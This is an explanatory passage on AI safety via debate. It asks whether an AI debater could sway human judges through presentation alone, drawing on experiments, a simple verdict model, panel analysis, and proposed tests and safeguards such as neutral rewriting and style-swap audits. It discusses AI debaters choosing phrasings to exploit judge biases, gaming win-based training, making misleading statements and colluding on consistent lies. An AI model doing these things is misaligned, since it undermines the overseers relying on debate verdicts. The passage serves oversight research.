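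The correct side has an advantage when two copies of the same model debate, but it can lose that advantage if the wrong side has a better debater. If I is 100 points higher than C, the formula gives the correct side only a 36% chance of winning.

### Signs of presentation in the verdicts

In all three experiments with AI debaters and human judges, both sides used the same model, and Khan and Carro also gave both sides the same word limit. The two arguments in a debate were therefore probably similar in style, which makes the contest fair but removes most of the differences that would show whether style affects verdicts. The word limits matter because Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust a longer explanation more even when it doesn't help them judge the answer.

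The best evidence about why judges made mistakes comes from Khan and colleagues, who read the transcript and the judge's explanation for every wrong verdict. In debates, the most common cause was a weak argument from the correct side, usually because the debater chose poor quotations. With a single adviser, judges most often went wrong because they failed to get the adviser to reveal an important passage. Both causes concern missing evidence, but judges may not notice when style sways them, as the experiments on rhyme and word order suggest.

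Rahman and colleagues had two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, check each transcript against a list of persuasion strategies. Both found conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of the debates but rarely found stories, attempts to build rapport or appeals to empathy. Single advisers also seldom used emotional strategies, even though their instructions encouraged "persuasive rhetoric and emotional resonance where appropriate" and put winning above honesty. The list covers types of argument, so it can't show whether one side's sentences were easier to read.

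Confident verdicts were more accurate than hesitant ones in both Khan's and Carro's experiments, which would not be expected if smooth but empty arguments made people sure of wrong answers. In Khan's debates without questions from the judge, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time and made up about two-thirds of the total. In Carro's experiment, where judges had no verified evidence, the corresponding accuracy was 74%, compared with 61% for all the verdicts in that analysis. One in four of those confident verdicts was therefore still wrong. Rahman's judges were also overconfident, especially when they reported confidence above 80%.

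Debates between unequal writers would reveal more about the effect of presentation. *This House Debates AI* (2026) describes Oxford-style debates, a formal kind of public debate, between a language model and human experts. Five raters scored each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model generally scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but similarly on evidence, originality and persuasiveness. It won 51.2% of its debates, so better presentation did not bring a clear advantage. However, the arguments also differed in content, and the raters were choosing the better debater rather than the true answer.

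### AI judges

AI judges may not share human biases, so their verdicts can't replace experiments with people. In Carro's experiments, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Elasky and Nakasako found that AI judges tended to accept plausible-sounding arguments when both debaters were wrong.

The order of the arguments can also affect AI judges. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that they favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns. Khan and Carro had both debaters write at the same time, so neither had the last word. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* also found that the argument rated as better does not always win, because models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed but received higher ratings for quality when they argued against it.

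### How to test style directly

None of these experiments changed only the wording or layout of one side's argument while keeping its content the same. The simplest way to do this would be to take finished debates on questions with known answers and add headings, bold type and lists to one side without changing its wording. A change in meaning then could not explain the result.

Testing the effect of wording would take more care. An editor would write a plain and a polished version of each argument, with the same claims, numbers, quotations and qualifications in the same order. Both versions should also be about the same length, because polishing easily adds material, as it did with the LinkedIn posts.

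Other people would then need to check that the meaning had not changed. One group would list every claim in the plain version, and another would do the same for the polished one. A third group, unaware of the purpose, would compare the lists, and the researchers would drop any pair of versions in which a claim had appeared, disappeared or become more certain. This would be better than only asking people whether the two versions mean the same thing, which is not enough because McGlone and Tofighbakhsh's pilot readers missed several changes in the rhyming sayings. Separate readers would confirm that the polished version was easier to read.

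Each debate would have four versions, and each judge would see only one. The researchers would also randomise which side appeared first. The invented results below show how the design could distinguish polish that only sways judges from polish that helps them follow the reasoning.

| Version | Accuracy if polish only sways judges | Accuracy if polish makes reasoning clearer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side polished | 60% | 60% |
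| Correct side polished | 63% | 64% |
| Wrong side polished | 57% | 62% |
| Both sides polished | 60% | 66% |

Polish moves verdicts towards the side that has it by 3 percentage points in the first column and 1 in the second (half the difference between the second and third rows). In the second column, polishing the wrong side raises accuracy because it makes the flaws in that side's argument easier to see.

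### The number of verdicts needed

A test of style has to be able to detect a small shift, since the earlier estimates for print, pictures and concrete verbs ranged from about one to five verdicts in a hundred. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the number of verdicts needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is the accuracy with the correct side polished and p₂ the accuracy with the wrong side polished. The table assumes that judges are right 60% of the time when neither side is polished.

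| Shift towards the polished side | p₁ and p₂ | Verdicts needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 61% and 59% | 9,400 |
| 2 percentage points | 62% and 58% | 2,350 |
| 3 percentage points | 63% and 57% | 1,040 |
| 5 percentage points | 65% and 55% | 370 |

Comparing these two versions greatly reduces the number of verdicts the experiment needs. If the researchers instead compared debates in which only the correct side was polished with debates in which neither side was, a shift of 3 points would produce a difference of 3 points rather than 6, and they would need about 4,100 verdicts per version.

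The existing experiments were too small for such a test. If Carro and colleagues had polished the correct side for half of their first 92 judges and the wrong side for the others, they could have reliably detected only shifts of about 14 points or more. With Rahman's 448 debates, the smallest reliably detectable shift would have been about 6.5 points, even if every verdict had come from a different person.

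The researchers would also need many debates, because polish may help some arguments more than others. Suppose the shift averages 3 points but varies between debates with a standard deviation of 5 points. The number of verdicts needed per version then rises from 1,040 to about 2,290 with 40 debates, but only to about 1,330 with 100 debates. With 100 debates, around 670 people who each judged eight of them could provide enough verdicts for all four versions.

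If polish has no effect, the researchers would want to show that any shift is smaller than 3 points, as Henderson and colleagues did for concrete wording. Ignoring variation between debates, this would take about 1,140 verdicts per version. Testing whether verified quotations reduce the effect of polish would take about four times as many verdicts in total as detecting a 3-point shift, even if the quotations removed that shift completely.

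## Could an AI debater win with presentation alone?

Researchers have proved that the correct side can win a debate under ideal conditions, but in their proofs the judge does not react to prose style. Whether an AI debater could win with presentation alone in practice depends on how strongly judges respond to presentation compared with arguments, and on whether both sides can use presentation equally well.

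### What debate theory assumes about the judge

Debate is one form of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people can't check directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. Debate theory assumes that human judgment is reliable on these easier problems.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that reads a statement and answers "true" or "false". The algorithm must run in polynomial time, so its running time grows only moderately as the question gets longer. They proved that, with perfect play, debates before such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They chose a suitable judge for each problem, so the result shows what debate could achieve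 with the right judge. Experiments are still needed to find out whether people are good enough judges. Irving and colleagues worried that people would judge arguments by what they already believed.

Later researchers made the debaters more realistic but changed the judge much less. The 2018 proof relied on an honest debater with practically unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest debater can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that takes exponentially more. Their method also works when the judge's answers vary at random. The verifier settles a dispute by asking the judge the same question many times and averaging the answers, which assumes that the answers are independent.

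*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of a debater that hides a flaw by splitting an easy question into parts too hard for either side to check. In the paper's protocol, one system (the prover) splits a claim into smaller claims, and the other (the estimator) gives each a probability of being true. The prover picks a smaller claim whose probability it disputes, and the process repeats until a human judges the last claim.

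To win, an honest prover needs a stable argument, meaning one that small errors in its parts can't overturn. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority holds as long as fewer than a sixth of all the studies are wrong. Three of the researchers later found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in an early version of the main theorem.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees for the same kind of problem. They note that all earlier debate theory treats human judgment as a black box that answers any question, and they prove that no method restricted to questioning the black box can do substantially better than theirs.

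Their framework defines the correct answer to the final, simplest claim as whatever the human judge says. It also treats the judge's answer as depending only on the question, so the proofs leave out any separate effect of good or bad writing. They show that debate can extend human judgment to harder problems, but they are not evidence that people resist polished arguments.

### Random error and shared bias

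Judges make random errors when they misread a sentence or lose concentration. These errors differ from judge to judge, so asking more people helps. But if all judges share a bias, such as finding rhyming claims slightly more believable, asking another judge doesn't correct it.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) suggests a way to allow for some shared errors. The method assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. The debater attacking a claim may change the human answers to up to that fraction of questions. The claim wins only if some argument for it still holds after these changes.

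Deciding which questions to count is difficult. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer towards unusual questions that people get wrong. Wording creates the same problem. If a question has 1,000 natural phrasings and people answer it wrongly in ten of them, they are right for 99% of phrasings, but a debater that finds one of the ten can use it every time.

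In the discussion of Irving's post, a reader asked how anyone could measure ε without known answers to compare with the human ones. One suggestion was to check against larger teams with more time and expertise. Another was to raise ε until the method stopped being useful and then lower it slightly, which bases the value on what is practical rather than what is safe. Neither suggestion works for a bias that experts share.

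### A simple model of a verdict

To compare evidence and presentation, we can put them on the same scale. The evidence margin, m, is how far the content of the arguments favours the correct side. The style shift, s, is how far presentation alone moves the verdict towards the wrong side. Both are in units of the judge's random error. The judge's overall impression is m − s plus an error drawn from a bell curve with a spread of 1, and the correct side wins if the total is above zero. The probability of this is

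P(correct side wins) = Φ(m − s),

where Φ again gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. If the correct side has the better presentation, s is negative.

| Evidence margin | No style shift | s = 0.1 | s = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 69% | 66% | 55% |
| m = 1 | 84% | 82% | 74% |
| m = 2 | 98% | 97% | 95% |

The same style shift hurts the correct side most when the evidence is closely balanced. At s = 0.37, it lowers the correct side's chance of winning by 14 percentage points when m is 0.5, but by only 3 when m is 2. The wrong side becomes the favourite only if s is larger than m.

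These shifts are illustrative. The larger one has the same value as the corrected average effect of repetition (g = 0.37), but published effect sizes can't be put directly into the formula. The model divides each shift by the random error in one judge's comparison of two whole arguments, while d, g and dz use different spreads. Most of the published effects also come from single statements.

### An estimate from detective stories

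An experiment on debates gives a more relevant estimate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate between AI systems and decided which of two suspects had committed a crime. The debates covered four detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, a model had rewritten one side's later speeches to be longer, use more technical language, contain fallacies or use more information from earlier in the debate. The rewritten side accused the culprit in some debates and an innocent person in others.

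The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In the model, this corresponds to a style shift of about 0.2 (range roughly 0.07 to 0.37). The four kinds of rewriting had estimated effects of 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

This estimate is probably too high for presentation alone. Fallacies change the reasoning, and the longer speeches included an extra supporting reason. Technical language came closest to a pure change of style, with an estimated effect of 7.2 points, but its confidence interval included zero. Liu and colleagues also tested each rewritten debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away, which favoured rewrites that worked, at least on AI judges.

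The opponent also had no chance to respond, because the researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. An opponent in a real debate could have pointed out a fallacy or asked what a technical term meant, so the experiment doesn't test one of the main protections debate is supposed to offer.

Even so, a shift of 0.2 is a useful working figure. A shift of that size against the correct side would make judges more likely to pick the wrong side only in debates they would otherwise get right less than 58% of the time. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, it would have lowered overall accuracy from 58.6% to about 51%. In the debates about hidden stories by Khan and colleagues, it would have lowered accuracy only from 88% to about 84%. Both calculations treat every debate in an experiment as equally difficult, but a few close debates would account for most of the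 changed verdicts.

### Larger panels

Irving and colleagues suggested using a majority vote of several judges. Suppose instead that 25 judges each score how strongly they favour one side, with independent random errors. Averaging the scores divides the random error by √25, or 5, but leaves m and s unchanged, so the correct side wins with probability Φ(5(m − s)). The table uses m = 0.5.

| Style shift | One judge | Average of 25 judges |
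|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 98% |
| 0.37 | 55% | 74% |
| 0.6 | 46% | 31% |

A panel is more accurate than one judge when m is greater than s and less accurate when m is smaller. With a style shift of 0.6, one judge still gets nearly half of the verdicts right because random errors sometimes cancel the bias. A panel removes most of that random error, so it is wrong more often. A simple majority vote follows the same pattern but uses less information, so with s = 0.37 it would be right about 70% of the time instead of 74%.

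The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each person is independently right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret votes don't guarantee this independence. People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same evidence or learned to think in similar ways.

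Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* adapts Condorcet's theorem to jurors who share evidence. It shows that as the jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the probability that the shared evidence isn't misleading, which may be well below 100%. Judges of an AI debate all read the same transcript, so adding more judges doesn't remove the risk that the transcript is misleading.

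For example, suppose m − s is 0.5 in 80% of debates and −0.2 in the other 20%. One judge would be right 64% of the time and a panel of 25 about 83%. An enormous panel would do slightly worse than the panel of 25, at 80%, because it would get every debate where m − s is negative wrong.

Partly shared errors limit a panel's accuracy even when presentation has no effect. If a fifth of the variation in judges' errors comes from something they all experience, such as a confusing paragraph, a panel of 25 with m = 0.5 is right about 85% of the time, compared with 99% if their errors were independent.

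### Selection among phrasings

A debater can word an argument in many ways without changing whether it is valid. Pfau and Irving (2025) warn more generally in *Unexploitable search* that when a task has many acceptable solutions, a system can choose among them in ways that serve another goal, and checking each solution for correctness won't prevent this.

Suppose a debater writes many phrasings of the same argument and picks the one it expects to shift the judge most. If the phrasings' style shifts have a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 16 will on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 0.18. The best of 1,000 gains about 0.32, which is less than twice as much from over 60 times as many phrasings. These figures assume that the debater can perfectly predict the judge's reactions. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the judge's actual reactions,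 the gains are half as large.

The debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment already used selection from 16 candidates, and the judges were still right 88% of the time. But both sides used selection, and it could favour better evidence as well as better presentation.

Presentation can have effects even when the verdict is right. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that an honest debater can still choose which true claims to mention, how to frame them and what order to put them in. In their mathematical example, a debater changes the probabilities it reports by amounts too small to affect who wins. These changes reveal information about a separate question, which can add up to a substantial amount over many rounds. They propose checking for consistent deviations across several rounds, which reduces the debater's freedom but gives the verifier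 more work.

### Training that rewards wins

In the model, a debater's chance of winning depends only on m − s, the correct side's margin minus the style shift. With m = 0.5 and no style shift, the wrong side wins 31% of the time. It can raise this to 34% by improving its presentation by 0.1, or by finding evidence that reduces the correct side's margin by 0.1. Training that rewards only wins rewards both equally, so it will encourage whichever is easier to find. Better wording may be easier to find than good evidence for a false claim.

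Wen and colleagues found that training models on human approval made people more likely to approve wrong answers, though they did not separate style from content. Liu and colleagues told models which rhetorical strategies to use, so their experiment doesn't show whether models would learn those strategies if rewarded for winning.

Irving and colleagues discuss the objection that training AI systems to be convincing sounds dangerous. One alternative, rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, could teach them to agree on lies that sound consistent, because the designers have no independent test of honesty. Keeping the debaters opposed gives each a reason to expose the other's lies.

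The size of the reward can also encourage risky behaviour. A debater that expects to lose risks little by trying something unpredictable, and Irving and colleagues note that it might do so by making misleading statements. They suggest asking judges to give a graded score instead of just picking a winner, so that a risky tactic that usually makes the argument worse also lowers the debater's average reward. Graded scores take more effort to give, and a judge influenced by style could still score the smoother argument higher.

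### Many smaller questions

A small bias can do more damage when a conclusion depends on many separate judgments. Suppose a judge has to get 20 smaller questions right, each with m = 2. Without a style shift, the chance of getting all of them right is 63%. A shift of 0.1 on every question lowers it to 56%, and a shift of 0.37 lowers it to 35%.

Debate avoids some of this by following one line of argument at a time. At each level of Li and colleagues' protocol, the opponent picks one smaller claim at random, giving more weight to those that matter most to the conclusion. Suppose a debater claims that two-thirds of a set of papers support a conclusion, when fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers it counts as support then don't support the conclusion, so the opponent has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim. With three such levels, the opponent may reach the falsehood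 in only one of 64 debates, so catching it with 95% probability takes about 190 debates.

Human error makes this harder for the honest side too. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of true final claims, and a single rejection is enough to defeat the whole answer, an honest debater would win all 190 debates only 15% of the time. Asking several judges about each final claim would fix this if their errors were random, but not if a claim's wording misleads nearly everyone.

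*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) argues that AI safety research contains many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard for judging the result and where human judgment is systematically flawed. It also argues that debate does not yet have a good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other. For example, five polished summaries of the same mistaken study could look like five independent reasons to believe its conclusion.

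### Truths that are hard to explain

Presentation may matter most when the wrong answer is easier to explain. A correct argument might depend on several exceptions or an unfamiliar idea, while the other debater can appeal to a common belief in one sentence. If a word limit lowers m from 1 to 0.6, the correct side's chance of winning falls from 84% to 73%, even if neither debater writes misleadingly. A style shift of 0.37 would have about the same effect.

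Debate protocols sometimes deliberately restrict the arguments debaters can use. Irving and colleagues favour short statements partly because they give a dangerous system less room to manipulate the judge. Li and colleagues reject arguments that are too sensitive to errors. For example, if exactly 50 of 99 papers support a claim, one mistake could reverse the majority, so the debater defending the claim loses even if all 50 papers are sound. This rule is sensible when human judgments are imprecise, but it prevents some correct arguments from winning.

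### When both sides write well

The style shift is the difference between two debaters' presentation, so it can be small even when both write very persuasively. Irving and colleagues propose having copies of the same model debate each other, which gives both sides the same writing ability. Some differences will remain by chance. If s varies from debate to debate around an average of zero, with a spread of t, the correct side wins with probability

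Φ(m / √(1 + t²)).

With m = 0.5 and a spread of 0.37, the judge picks the right side 68% of the time, compared with 69% when the two sides are always equally well presented. If a shift of 0.37 always favoured the wrong side, accuracy would fall to 55%. Presentation therefore reduces accuracy much more when it consistently helps the wrong side than when it helps each side equally often.

Debaters of equal ability may still differ in how well they present their arguments. A debater with a weak case has more reason to work on style, while its opponent may use its limited words for evidence. If the two sides have different tasks, as the prover and estimator do, training can also make one side better at its role than the other. Researchers can check for these differences by measuring the style of winning and losing arguments separately for correct and incorrect answers.

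An opponent can also warn the judge. If one debater uses a technical term to make a weak point sound rigorous, the other can restate the point in plain words. Liu and colleagues found that people who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the tactics may have protected them. But they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have already rejected.

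Debate judges try to work out the truth from the start. In experiments, doing this nearly removed the effect of repetition, and most of the other measured effects of presentation are small. However, presentation still influenced judges when Liu and colleagues offered them a bonus for the correct answer.

Presentation alone is therefore unlikely to win a debate when the judge can see that the evidence clearly favours the correct side. It could decide a close debate, though, and close debates may not be rare, because debate is needed for questions that are hard to judge.

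### Fixed formats and neutral rewriting

The safeguard with the least downside is to give both sides the same format, with equal word limits and no headings or bold text. This makes sense even without a direct test of how formatting affects debate verdicts. A strict word limit has a greater downside, because it can prevent the correct side from explaining a difficult point.

Speaking order is also part of the format. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order in every version. The correct side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference may be due to the stories themselves. Having both sides write at the same time, as Khan and Carro did, avoids differences in speaking order with almost no drawbacks.

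A stronger measure is neutral rewriting, in which another AI system puts both arguments into the same plain style. The debate experiments described above did not test it. Rewriting would reduce s, but it could also reduce m by losing a qualification or weakening an explanation. Suppose m is 0.5, and rewriting reduces s to 0 but also lowers m to 0.4. Accuracy rises from 62% to 66% if s was 0.2, but falls from 67% to 66% if s was 0.05.

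Rewriting also gives a third system influence over the debate. If that system explains common beliefs more clearly than unusual ones, it may make a wrong answer clearer than the right one when the wrong answer is widely believed. Each debater could check its rewritten argument and object to any change in meaning, which would take extra computing time but little human time. People would still need to compare a sample of the originals and rewrites, because a debater might object to an accurate rewrite just for making its argument less appealing.

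### Warnings and help for judges

Warnings are easy to give, but the experiments on rhyme provide only weak evidence that they work. Warnings can also make people overcorrect. A judge who distrusts all smooth writing might mark down a correct argument for being clear.

Judges may not recognise the bias they should guard against. When Liu and colleagues asked people directly about bias after the debate, only 30% identified the rewritten side and 11% identified the type of bias. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before choosing a winner. Courts have used similar checklists, but debate researchers still need to test whether these checklists make human judges more accurate.

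*Can we trust the judge* proposes that a third AI system flag statements likely to exploit known biases, while researchers measure how well each judge separates true statements from misleading ones. The proposal is untested. The flags could help judges if the system recognised such statements reliably. If it often flagged honest arguments, it would create another shared bias, since every judge would see the same mistaken warning.

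### Checks of the evidence

Checking evidence, unlike controlling style, increases m. The best example is the program Khan and colleagues used to check that quotations matched the hidden story exactly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate can do better than a single adviser in such experiments because it brings out relevant passages for the judge. It also reports that earlier studies of mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains.

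In Liu's experiment, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The researchers did not assign people to focus on physical evidence, so better judges may have chosen to. The difference is still a good reason to test instructions that direct attention to evidence.

When both sides quote from a trusted text, it is easy to check that each quotation is exact. Checking whether a quotation is misleading, or whether an outside source is reliable, takes much more work. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can verify, so style could not affect whether a proof is judged valid. People would still have to decide whether the formal statement matched the original question.

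*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies a similar idea to people deciding whether to accept one model's answer. They accept it only if it passes a series of checks. The guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out a check incorrectly. This is more realistic than assuming a perfect judge, but it requires measuring both error rates for each use. If persuasive writing makes people carry out checks less carefully, the measurements need to include persuasive writing.

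### Audits that swap styles

An audit can measure the style shift with a simpler version of the experiment proposed earlier. The auditors make a second version of each debate, in which the two sides swap styles but keep their arguments, and a separate group of judges reads each version. If only the arguments matter, the judges should be equally accurate on both versions.

The two accuracies are enough to estimate both quantities in the model. Suppose judges are right 63% of the time when the correct side has the more persuasive style, and 57% when the wrong side has it. These correspond to values of 0.33 and 0.18 on the bell curve. Their average, about 0.25, estimates m, and half their difference, about 0.08, estimates s. The main difficulty is the number of judges, since detecting a shift this small takes about 1,000 verdicts for each version. The auditors would also need to repeat the test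 as the debaters improved, because a result for older debaters may not apply to newer ones.

Swapping can also protect individual verdicts from style. Suppose 24 judges read a debate with m = 0.5 and s = 0.37. If they all read the same version, their average score favours the correct side 74% of the time. If 12 read each version, the style shift helps the correct side in one half of the panel and hurts it equally in the other, so it cancels out of the average and accuracy rises to 99%. Training could use this average as the reward, so that a debater gained nothing from style alone.

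This works only if the swap leaves the arguments unchanged and style affects both sides equally. It also can't correct for a debater that simplifies its case by leaving out an important qualification, because the qualification will be missing from both versions.
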